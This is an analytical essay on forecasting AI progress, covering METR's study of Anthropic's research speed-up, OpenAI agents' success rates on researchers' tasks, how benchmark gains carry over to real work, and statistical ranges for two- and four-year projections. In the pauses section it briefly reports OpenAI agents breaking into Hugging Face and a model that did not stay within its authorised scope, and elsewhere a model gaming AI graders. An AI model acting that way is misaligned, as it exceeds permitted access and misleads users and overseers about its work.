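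AI companies' combined revenue can grow at an increasing rate even when no single company's growth rate rises. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total. The combined rate will stay high only if Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year from a much larger base.

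### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence for a speed-up comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their report on 5 November. According to a review by the blogger Zvi that quotes the report, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, about 15 interviews with key staff, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

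METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which includes some private benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff also considered other evidence and judge overall that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and AP reports some disagreement within the team.

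Much of the case depends on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi argues that data from public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged slope, but that the internal models rule this out.

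The philosopher Toby Ord still thinks a one-time step explains a good part of the result. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and once he allows for the jump that such runs usually bring, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Luisa Rodriguez, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this the best objection she has seen, and also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris points out that METR's staff did not rely mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of their evidence that Anthropic let them publish. That answers the charge that METR misread one graph, but outsiders still have only the published graph to go on, and it supports 1.4 nearly as well as 1.9.

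METR also tried other statistical methods and other sets of benchmarks and models, and according to Rodriguez almost every version gave a figure near two. One odd test or model is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but all the versions could still share a fault. Infobae reports that METR thinks the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the measured one, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.6.

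The index also consists mostly of tasks that a program or another model can grade, and METR doesn't know whether progress on messier work has sped up as much. The index could also understate the speedup. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that the rise in Anthropic's mathematics scores has not sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

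### How much of it AI caused

METR's staff attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though they call this estimate very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as Ord reads it, AI alone would have made it about 1.3 times as fast.

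They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. They are confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the scores began rising faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

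But other things changed at about that time, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. In the document released with Mythos, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research and said AI had not helped significantly. If both accounts are right, AI's share went from minor to dominant in less than a year.

Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redactions included estimates of how much training had sped up, the split of progress between compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. An outsider would need these figures to separate AI's contribution from the rest. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of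 Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* summarises their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, while leaving open how much of the gain came from AI. This is compatible with METR's result, because METR ruled out only a faster increase in training compute, and a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. AI assistance is also a form of spending, because it uses computing power. If Anthropic's researchers run ten times as many agents, one analyst may count the increase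 as AI assistance and another may count it as spending.

If the gains came mainly from AI getting better, they should continue as long as the models improve, but if they came mainly from buying more of everything, they will last only as long as budgets grow.

### When the loop compounds and when it fades

People who expect progress to keep speeding up rely on a feedback argument that requires three premises: better AI makes research faster, faster research produces more capable AI, and each gain in speed outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next improvement.

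There is good evidence for the first premise, but not for the size of the effect. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, and coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the output of code. The eightfold rise exceeds that limit, and Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with him. A commenter on Kwa's essay describes a team that now tests more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before, which would mean that most of the additional code does not add to progress.

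Workers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work vary too widely to settle the question. In METR's survey of AI use, respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's staff, who know how often people overestimate such gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from their best internal model at about twelvefold, but METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what researchers said they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute.

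The second premise can fail if research gets stuck on something that AI does not speed up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees two such limits, tasks that are hard to automate and the compute needed for experiments. Choosing what to try may be one of the hard-to-automate tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with every core idea for GPT-6.2 Astra, but some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding assistant. METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view changed several times as more data arrived.

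The third premise decides whether the loop compounds. Suppose a laboratory keeps doubling its effective compute through better algorithms. Let d be how many times more research each doubling needs than the one before it, and s how many times faster research runs after each doubling. Then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / s

The table starts from a first doubling that takes 12 months.

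| Extra difficulty (d) | Extra speed (s) | Months for four doublings in turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 | 35 months |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 15, 19, 23 | 69 months |

When s is larger than d, each doubling takes less time than the last. The times in the first row would never total more than 60 months, however many doublings followed. Unlimited doublings in 60 months are impossible, so some physical limit would have to break the pattern before then. When d is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though AI still makes research faster after every doubling.

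A measured speed-up does not show that s exceeds d. Suppose d is 1.2, and growth in staff and computing power has been just enough to keep each doubling at a year. AI then doubles the speed of research once and adds no further speed-up. Progress runs at twice the old pace at first, but the laboratory reaches harder problems sooner, while staff and computing power grow no faster than before. The pace falls to 1.5 times the old one after two years and 1.3 times after four. Over those four years the laboratory makes a little over six years' worth of progress at the old pace, compared with eight if the doubled pace had lasted. METR's ratio of 1.9 could reflect the start of either a compounding loop or a temporary speed-up like this one.

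METR had reasons to expect a weaker effect. It wrote that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends on computing power (from the German version of its report, reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Doubling the pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. AI labour could be that input, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company has seen the figures needed to estimate d.

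Several forecasters have moved their dates earlier since the report. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and now says the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In *AI 2027*, research first reaches this speed in early 2027, so on METR's estimate Anthropic is a few months ahead of the scenario. These forecasters are all responding to the same report, so their forecasts add little evidence beyond it.

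### The case for slowing

Ord's first reason to expect a slowdown is the rising cost of reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning. Companies got large gains by spending a growing share of their budgets on both, but that share can't keep growing. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this limit would slow the growth of time horizons in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not clearly arrived by November 2026, which is evidence against the 2026 date but very weak evidence against the argument itself.

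Companies' use of their own agents may follow the same course. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At that monthly growth rate, usage would rise more than 300-fold in a year, to almost $800,000 a day per researcher. The same work will probably cost far less a year from now, but usage must still soon grow more slowly, and any speed-up that depends on its present growth will weaken.

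In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson mentions other possible explanations for METR's result: the faster pace could be a one-time jump, a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning, or the result of companies targeting the measures themselves. He also argues that even real acceleration would be concentrated in mathematics and coding, where results are easy to verify. If he is right, the index could keep speeding up while progress on the work most funders care about does not.

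The case for a slowdown is therefore stronger at four years than at two. METR saw no bottleneck for the coming year, but by 2030 tighter budgets would slow progress unless AI's own contribution made up the difference.

### Pauses and shelved releases

Companies can also slow down on purpose, and the timing can't be predicted from trend lines. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, for two weeks according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, and it then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to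 slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

So far this restraint has had little visible effect on the measurements. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only weeks after the date planned for its shelved predecessor. Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in September or October, around the time of Amodei's call or after it. At 14 points a year, a two-week halt would reduce progress on Epoch's index by about half a point, less than the error in a single score. A year's halt by all the leading companies would reduce it by 14 points, or almost three doublings of the time horizon. A halt by one company would have a smaller effect, because its rivals would continue and the lead already changes hands every few weeks.

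If a company pauses its releases but keeps training, forecasts about public models will be too high, though forecasts about what its own staff can use may still be right. Pauses are also more likely when progress is fast, since stronger models cause more serious incidents. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is likely should therefore also think a pause is more likely.

In late November OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, has improved during pretraining. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the figures to pace the industry. Publishing these figures would let outsiders see some slowdowns. But a company could meet a limit on perplexity and still improve its models through reinforcement learning and run-time reasoning.

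## Whether test results carry over to research and writing

A speed-up that appeared only on tests would be of little use to someone planning a research programme. They need to know the carry-over, which is how much of a gain on tests also appears in real work.

### The sceptics' case

Naam argues that benchmarks have a built-in selection bias. Test makers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out tasks where success is a matter of opinion. The remaining tasks are tidier than most real work, even in software. Lee describes features of workplace tasks that benchmarks lack: one task often depends on others, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good.

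Training has a similar bias. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. According to Newsroom America, it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers can therefore improve models most on the kinds of task that tests can include. If such training is the main source of progress, test scores will be higher than performance on real work and will rise faster.

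Test results sometimes understate what agents can do. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game, all of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than you would expect from the agents' measured time horizons. These projects are unusually well specified, because existing software and standards define what the result should do. A time horizon averages over tasks that differ in clarity, so it can be too short for a compiler and too long for a vague request from a colleague.

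### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed evidence on real work comes from the requests that OpenAI's researchers make to coding agents. In its November update, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need. Measured in log-odds, agents improved slightly more on the longer tasks (1.28) than on the shorter ones (1.05).

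Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. The table gives rates for 1 August to 18 October, a period reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover broad groups of tasks.

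| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

These rates only partly fit the sceptics' argument. Software can test code more easily than it can test a message, yet agents did worst on code for inference and did well on communication, possibly because faulty code fails visibly while nobody reads a status report closely enough to reject a mediocre one. TechRadar notes that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct. The high rate for communication may therefore partly reflect lenient checking.

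### How OpenAI estimated success

In the September post that introduced these measurements, OpenAI says it used an AI agent to classify the sessions. It measured a task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would take, and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. The November comparison uses an updated method, according to EconoTimes, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

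Leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes can greatly distort the measured success rate. Suppose that of 100 sessions, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. Counting only the clear outcomes gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anything from 40% to 70%. Sessions with a clear outcome are also more likely to involve checkable work, so dropping the others reintroduces some of the selection bias that Naam criticises, even though every request came from a real researcher.

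An AI classifier can also make the trend look too steep. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI released that model after the period these figures cover, but earlier models may have the same tendency. If this tendency grows with each new model, the classifier will record more progress than researchers experience.

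OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate, which could raise or lower the average success rate without any change in the models. For example, if agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference code, the overall rate rises from 36% to 52% when monitoring grows from a fifth of these requests to half.

According to the September post, researchers used agents much more between January and August for technical help and for monitoring runs, which have high success rates and would raise the average success rate. They also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower it. Comparing only tasks of similar length removes part of the second effect but leaves most of the first, so the reported rise could be somewhat too large. OpenAI could check this by giving its October models the requests that researchers made in March.

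### Horizons in minutes and in hours

Naam uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also predicts task lengths from the models' scores on Epoch's index, assuming that every five points correspond to a doubling. This gives roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times his estimates from company data. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths more than 100-fold.

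OpenAI's published success rates give a rough check on Naam's figure. A logistic curve through the midpoints of the two October bands falls to 80% success for tasks of about 16 minutes and to 50% for tasks of about 2.2 hours. The match is partly luck, because Naam adjusts OpenAI's rates upwards and this calculation does not. The calculation also extrapolates from two points to tasks a tenth as long as those in the shorter band.

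Much of the 33-fold gap may arise because the two scales are based on different people's working times. METR timed generally skilled programmers, whereas OpenAI's researchers are specialists working on their own systems. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people like them, and such specialists are ten times faster, a 16-minute task would take METR's programmers 160 minutes, and the gap would shrink to 3.3-fold. But ten times is the upper end of the estimated difference in speed, and OpenAI says only that it estimated how long "a human" would take.

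The two measures also define failure differently. METR's program checks only the final result, but in OpenAI's November figures an agent fails if a person has to intervene, even for a small correction. According to the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% success rate without help would mean a rate above 70% if interventions were allowed.

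Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and finds that this makes little difference to his conclusions. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If a fifth of all requests fail because the agent lacks context, no model can have an 80% horizon above zero. A small error in the estimated share of such requests can therefore change the horizon greatly.

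Which measure to use depends on how people will use the model. A group that wants an agent to screen thousands of abstracts overnight needs the rate without help, whereas a researcher who works beside the agent all day can use the higher rate with help. This distinction also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built a "research intern" able to do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction on well-defined tasks.

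### A constant gap or a growing one

If real work stays a fixed factor behind the benchmarks, a benchmark projection predicts the right events too early. A 32-fold gap is five doublings. The table converts those doublings into a delay and shows how much of the delay would remain if specialists' speed explained a factor of ten in the gap.

| Doubling time | Delay from a 32-fold gap | Delay from a 3.2-fold gap |
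|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 12 months |

An 18-month delay matters a great deal to a two-year plan, but even with that delay, a four-year plan that assumes models will stay much as they are would still be wrong. A growing gap would be a bigger problem, because no fixed delay could correct for it. Naam believes the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

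The published rates for March and October support him at 80% success but much less at 50%. The same calculation gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes for March. By October the 50% horizon had grown to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months, which is close to the pace on METR's tests. The 80% horizon had grown only to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months.

The 80% result is fragile, however. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a doubling time of under eight months. The lower success rate would lengthen the horizon because it would make the fitted curve steeper. OpenAI's success rates on tasks of a few minutes would be better evidence of the 80% horizon than any extrapolation from tasks of several hours.

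The difference between the two horizons is still informative. Agents now finish many more long tasks than in March, but they may fail short ones nearly as often as they did then, perhaps because the requests are unclear. The improvement on long tasks helps people who can check the work and try again, but people who need a dependable agent gain little until it fails fewer short tasks.

The next table starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 and shows how much the projection depends on the growth rate. If benchmark horizons keep doubling every four months, the gap stays at 33-fold in the first row but grows to about 260-fold after two years in the second.

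| Doubling time on real requests | 80% horizon after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 17 hours | 27 weeks |
| 8 months | 2 hours | 17 hours |
| 19 months | 38 minutes | 1.5 hours |

Seven months of data from one company aren't enough to establish which row is right. Other evidence suggests that progress on real work is faster than the last row implies. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, has risen by 2.0 in log-odds since the benchmark came out. But those projects come with a written brief, so they leave out some of the vagueness that agents face inside OpenAI.

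The gap could also narrow because people change the work. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that existing jobs reflect what was efficient before AI, and that employers may now have strong reasons to make them less messy and easier to divide. Suppose a job has five steps, and an agent succeeds 95% of the time on four of them but only 40% on the fifth. It completes the job 33% of the time. If a person takes over the fifth step, the agent completes the other four 81% of the time. Extrapolating from success rates on today's requests would miss this kind of gain, which could come quickly because it doesn't require a better model.

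### Research that calls for judgment

Some research tasks are hard to divide in this way because the difficult step is deciding what to do. In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR tested two tasks that depend on judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR employees considered none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

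Even so, Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while the models of a year ago were "clearly below" it. A design can presumably pass that bar without METR's staff wanting to use it, which would reconcile the two results. These ratings have no unit, so a forecaster can't tell whether the next year will bring a useful evaluation or a slightly better borderline one. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. He welcomes the new tests but thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research.

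Research can be hard for a model even when its results can be checked reliably. METR also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entries are timed, so the scores are exact, but contestants have to find their own ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

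METR estimates that human contestants need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain. At that rate, it would have cost about $3,750 for people to match the best model's 1.5% gain. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget below which an agent gives better value for money than people, and above which people do. It was between $0 and $3,300 for the six models.

The speedrun was a hard test because by then volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Its maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original. People also spend most of their time on ideas that fail, so a model that tried more ideas at a lower cost could overtake them without being better at choosing which ones to try. All six models predate autumn 2026, and newer ones may do better.

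Researchers at OpenAI still see themselves as better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific text, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. One pretraining researcher said he was not at all sure that his advantage in choosing ideas would last. The researchers are rating their own skills, so their opinions may be too favourable. OpenAI's September post relies less on personal opinion, reporting that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce. This is weak evidence too, because deciding what to study takes few words even when a person does it.

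Anthropic's staff told METR about a similar division of labour. Infobae reports that research there advances mainly with AI's help and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Index scores can therefore rise quickly even while people make most of the important choices. Researchers in a university department could likewise get much more done even if no model could run a project.

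### Why mathematics may be an exception

In mathematics, test results have carried over to research unusually well. Models went from hard test problems to the Riemann hypothesis within months of nearly saturating FrontierMath. The test and the research task have almost the same form, because in both someone states a problem precisely and the model has to find an answer that others can verify. Mathematicians settled long ago what a famous conjecture means and why it matters, so the model doesn't have to make those judgments.

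Software can also check formal proofs quickly, so a developer can let a model attempt a theorem thousands of times and reinforce whatever succeeds, without asking a mathematician to read each attempt. A biologist who proposes a drug target, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether she was right, mostly because experiments on cells, animals or patients take time. A faster model can't shorten those experiments much. Gains in mathematics are therefore poor evidence of progress in fields that rely on experiments.

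Even within mathematics, test results carry over less well to work that software can't verify, such as explaining why the Riemann proof works or writing up a result for a top journal. Posing a fruitful question is harder still to score, because its value may not be clear for decades.

The fields most likely to follow mathematics are those where a researcher can state the goal exactly and check an attempt within minutes, such as formal software verification or the design of faster algorithms. The speedrun is a reason for caution about algorithm design, because it met both conditions and the models of mid-2026 still achieved very little on their own.

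### Why writing is hard to project

OpenAI's 69% success rate on communication tasks is weak evidence of how well models can write journal articles, which have to convince strangers. In the classification that OpenAI used in September, "communicate" covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. If the November figures use the same groups, many of the successes may be short messages to colleagues who already know the subject.

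Writing has no answer key, so researchers usually show judges two texts and ask which is better. Judges disagree, which caps the score a model can get. Suppose any two judges agree on 70% of pairs. If each has the same chance of picking the text that most judges would prefer, and they choose independently, that chance is about 82%. A model that always wrote the text most judges prefer would then win only about 82% of the votes. A forecaster who expects the score to approach 100% would mistake this cap for a slowdown in the model's progress.

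The choice of judges can even reverse the result. Suppose specialists prefer a model's literature review to a human's in 35% of comparisons, and general readers prefer it in 60%. If the panel has equal numbers of both, the model wins 47.5% of comparisons and appears slightly worse than the human author. If only a quarter of the judges are specialists, it wins about 54% and appears slightly better. Each result is correct for its own mix of readers, so a forecast that "AI will write better reviews than people by 2028" needs to state who will judge them.

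Standards for writing also change over time. Readers who have seen many texts with the same rhythm and phrasing may come to dislike a style they once found polished, so a text that won most comparisons in 2024 could lose them in 2028. The baseline for "human writing" changes too, because human authors use models for their own drafts. A preference score from 2024 may therefore mean something different four years later, unlike a mathematics score based on fixed problems and answers.

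Replacing human judges with a model would make tests cheaper, but METR's result on philosophical arguments is a reason to distrust the scores. A model that is worse than people at telling good arguments from bad ones can't reliably judge whether a paper's reasoning holds, and it may reward fluency instead. Training against such a grader would then raise scores each year without making the text more convincing to careful readers. thezvi describes a similar failure in GPT-6.2 Astra, which does very well on tests and solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user wants.

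Persuasion is easier to measure than quality, because a researcher can ask people for their opinion before and after they read a text, or count how many then donate money. A controlled trial with a fixed question could therefore support a trend line in a way that ratings of style can't. But the more persuasive a model becomes, the less an editor can infer from finding its paper convincing. A persuasive argument for a false conclusion is worse than a clumsy one, and a trend in persuasion doesn't show whether a model's conclusions will be true.

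Some parts of scholarly writing have right answers. An editor can check whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim, whether the numbers in the abstract match those in the tables, and whether a review has missed trials that meet its own criteria. Researchers could build fixed tests of these skills and extrapolate the scores as they do with other tests. A journal could then estimate when models will make fewer factual errors than its authors, which would be useful even if nobody can forecast when models will write papers worth reading.

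### How far to trust a projection for different work

A planner can therefore first ask how people would notice a failure at a given task, then decide how much to correct the benchmark trend. The corrections below are judgments and assume that the trend continues.

| Kind of task | Example | How to use a benchmark projection |
|---|---|---|
| Exact goal and a quick, reliable check | Proving a stated theorem, porting software | Use it as it stands, and allow for results that come early |
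| Clear goal, but the work depends on local knowledge | Running an analysis in a group's own code | Add six months to three years, and use the 80% horizon if nobody will supervise the agent |
| Measurable result, but no known route to it | Finding a faster training method | Expect some progress, but do not rely on a date |
| Slow check in the physical world | Testing a drug target | Project the analysis and the drafting separately from the experiment |
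| Success depends on people's judgment | Choosing a research question, writing for a particular readership | Run a small trial with the intended judges, and repeat it with each new generation of models |

The correction for local knowledge would be too small if the gap is growing, as Naam believes. Anyone relying on the correction should keep a set of the group's past tasks, with results the group has already checked, and give them to new models twice a year. Twenty or thirty tasks would be too few to measure a doubling time, but enough to notice if models stopped improving on the group's work while their test scores kept rising.

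## How wide the range should be at two and four years

A projection corrected for the kind of work is still a single number, and a planner also needs to know how far from it the outcome could fall. The margin of error on a trend line is too narrow for this because it allows for uncertainty about the average pace so far, but not for unusually fast or slow progress in the years ahead. For example, Ho and colleagues give an interval for the frontier's growth that converts to about 11 to 16 points a year on Epoch's index. Multiplying both ends by four gives a range only 21 points wide after four years.

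### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a method that allows for both. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals, and assumed that each year

change in log cost = drift + random shock

In a random walk with drift, the drift is the average yearly change, and shocks accumulate because each year starts from where the last one ended. Fitting an ordinary trend line instead means assuming that costs return to the line after a good year. The random walk seems closer to how language models improve, since later models kept the gains that came with the first reasoning models.

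A forecaster estimates the drift from the past m yearly steps and projects it forward. If K is the standard deviation of those steps, then after t years

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The t term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel each other. The t²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. If that estimate is wrong by one point a year, the forecast will be off by one point after one year and four points after four years, so the variance from this error grows with the square of the lead time. More past data shrinks only the second term. With three past steps, the two terms are equal at three years, and beyond that the error in the drift adds more variance than future shocks do.

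Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with falling costs. They made more than 6,000 projections, each based on five yearly steps from the historical record and reaching up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with what followed. Errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to good years tending to follow good years, so that the shocks cancel less than independent ones would. They found no significant bias in projections up to 11 years ahead.

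### The range for Epoch's index

The same formula can be applied to Epoch's index without taking logarithms, because the index already rises in a roughly straight line.

| September | Top score | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125.8 | |
| 2024 | 136.6 | 10.8 |
| 2025 | 150 | 13.4 |
| 2026 | 167 | 17 |

The steps average 13.7 points, and K is about 3.1. The central projection is therefore about 194 points in September 2028 and 222 in September 2030. The standard errors are 5.7 points (K × √3.33) for 2028 and 9.5 points (K × √9.33) for 2030.

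A 90% range extends 1.6 standard errors either side of the projection if K is known. With only three steps, the true K could plausibly be anything from 1.8 to 14. Farmer and Lafond allow for this uncertainty by using Student's t distribution, which gives wider ranges when data are scarce. The 90% range then extends 2.9 standard errors either side, from 178 to 211 in 2028 and from 194 to 250 in 2030. The low end for 2030 is the same as the central projection for 2028, so four slow years could bring only as much progress as two typical ones.

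These ranges are probably still too narrow. If squared errors on the index are also twice what the formula gives, the ranges widen to 171–218 and 183–261. The index's steps also look suspiciously regular. K is less than a quarter of the drift for the index, compared with about half for transistors and over four-fifths for computer memory in Farmer and Lafond's data. If the index had the same ratio as transistors, K would be 6.6, and a 90% range would extend 20 points either side after two years and 33 after four, even with the usual 1.6 standard errors.

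Errors in the scores also affect K. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 133 to 138 for o1-mini, the model used for the 2024 figure. If its true score was 133, K rises to 5.7.

The drift depends only on the first and last scores, because the average step is the total rise divided by the number of years. Measuring the index every quarter would improve the estimate of K but not of the drift. The last score, for 2026, comes from a later edition of the index than the others, and scores differ between editions, so the mismatch can distort the drift. Globaia, a website that reproduces the index, shows GPT-4 at 122. Starting from 122 instead of 125.8 would raise the drift to 15 points a year and the 2030 projection to 227. A planner making a real decision should take all the scores from one edition.

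Each step is also larger than the last, which is weak evidence that the drift is accelerating rather than constant, since three random steps would come out in rising order one time in six. But if the steps kept growing by 3.1 points a year, the index would reach 210 in 2028, just inside the original 90% range, and 266 in 2030, 16 points above it.

### Mixing several rates of progress

A forecaster who thinks the pace itself may change can project several rates and give each a probability. The weights below are purely illustrative.

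| Pace from September 2026 | Weight | September 2028 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 25% | 181 | 195 |
| 14 points a year | 50% | 195 | 223 |
| 28 points a year | 25% | 223 | 279 |

The middle rate is the recent trend. The slow rate is close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models since September 2024. The fast rate assumes that the whole frontier speeds up about as much as METR thinks Anthropic has sped up.

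Each case also needs its own yearly shocks. With K at 3.1 and the pace fixed within each case, the mixture gives a 90% range of 177 to 227 in 2028 and 190 to 284 in 2030. The low ends are close to the random walk's, but the high end for 2030 is 34 points higher. The random walk makes no special allowance for a doubling of the pace, because nothing like that happened in the three steps it is based on.

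The high end depends heavily on the weight given to the fast case, which nobody can measure. If the forecaster cuts that weight from 25% to 4% and adds the difference to the middle case, the top of the 90% range for 2030 falls from 284 to 237. She should therefore publish the weights with the range so that readers who disagree can substitute their own.

A mixture of only three rates also leaves gaps. This one gives almost no chance to scores between 240 and 260 in 2030, although they are plausible. Gaining 14 points a year for two years and 28 a year for the next two, for example, would lead to 251. Adding intermediate rates, or letting the pace change partway, fills the gaps without moving the ends of the range much.

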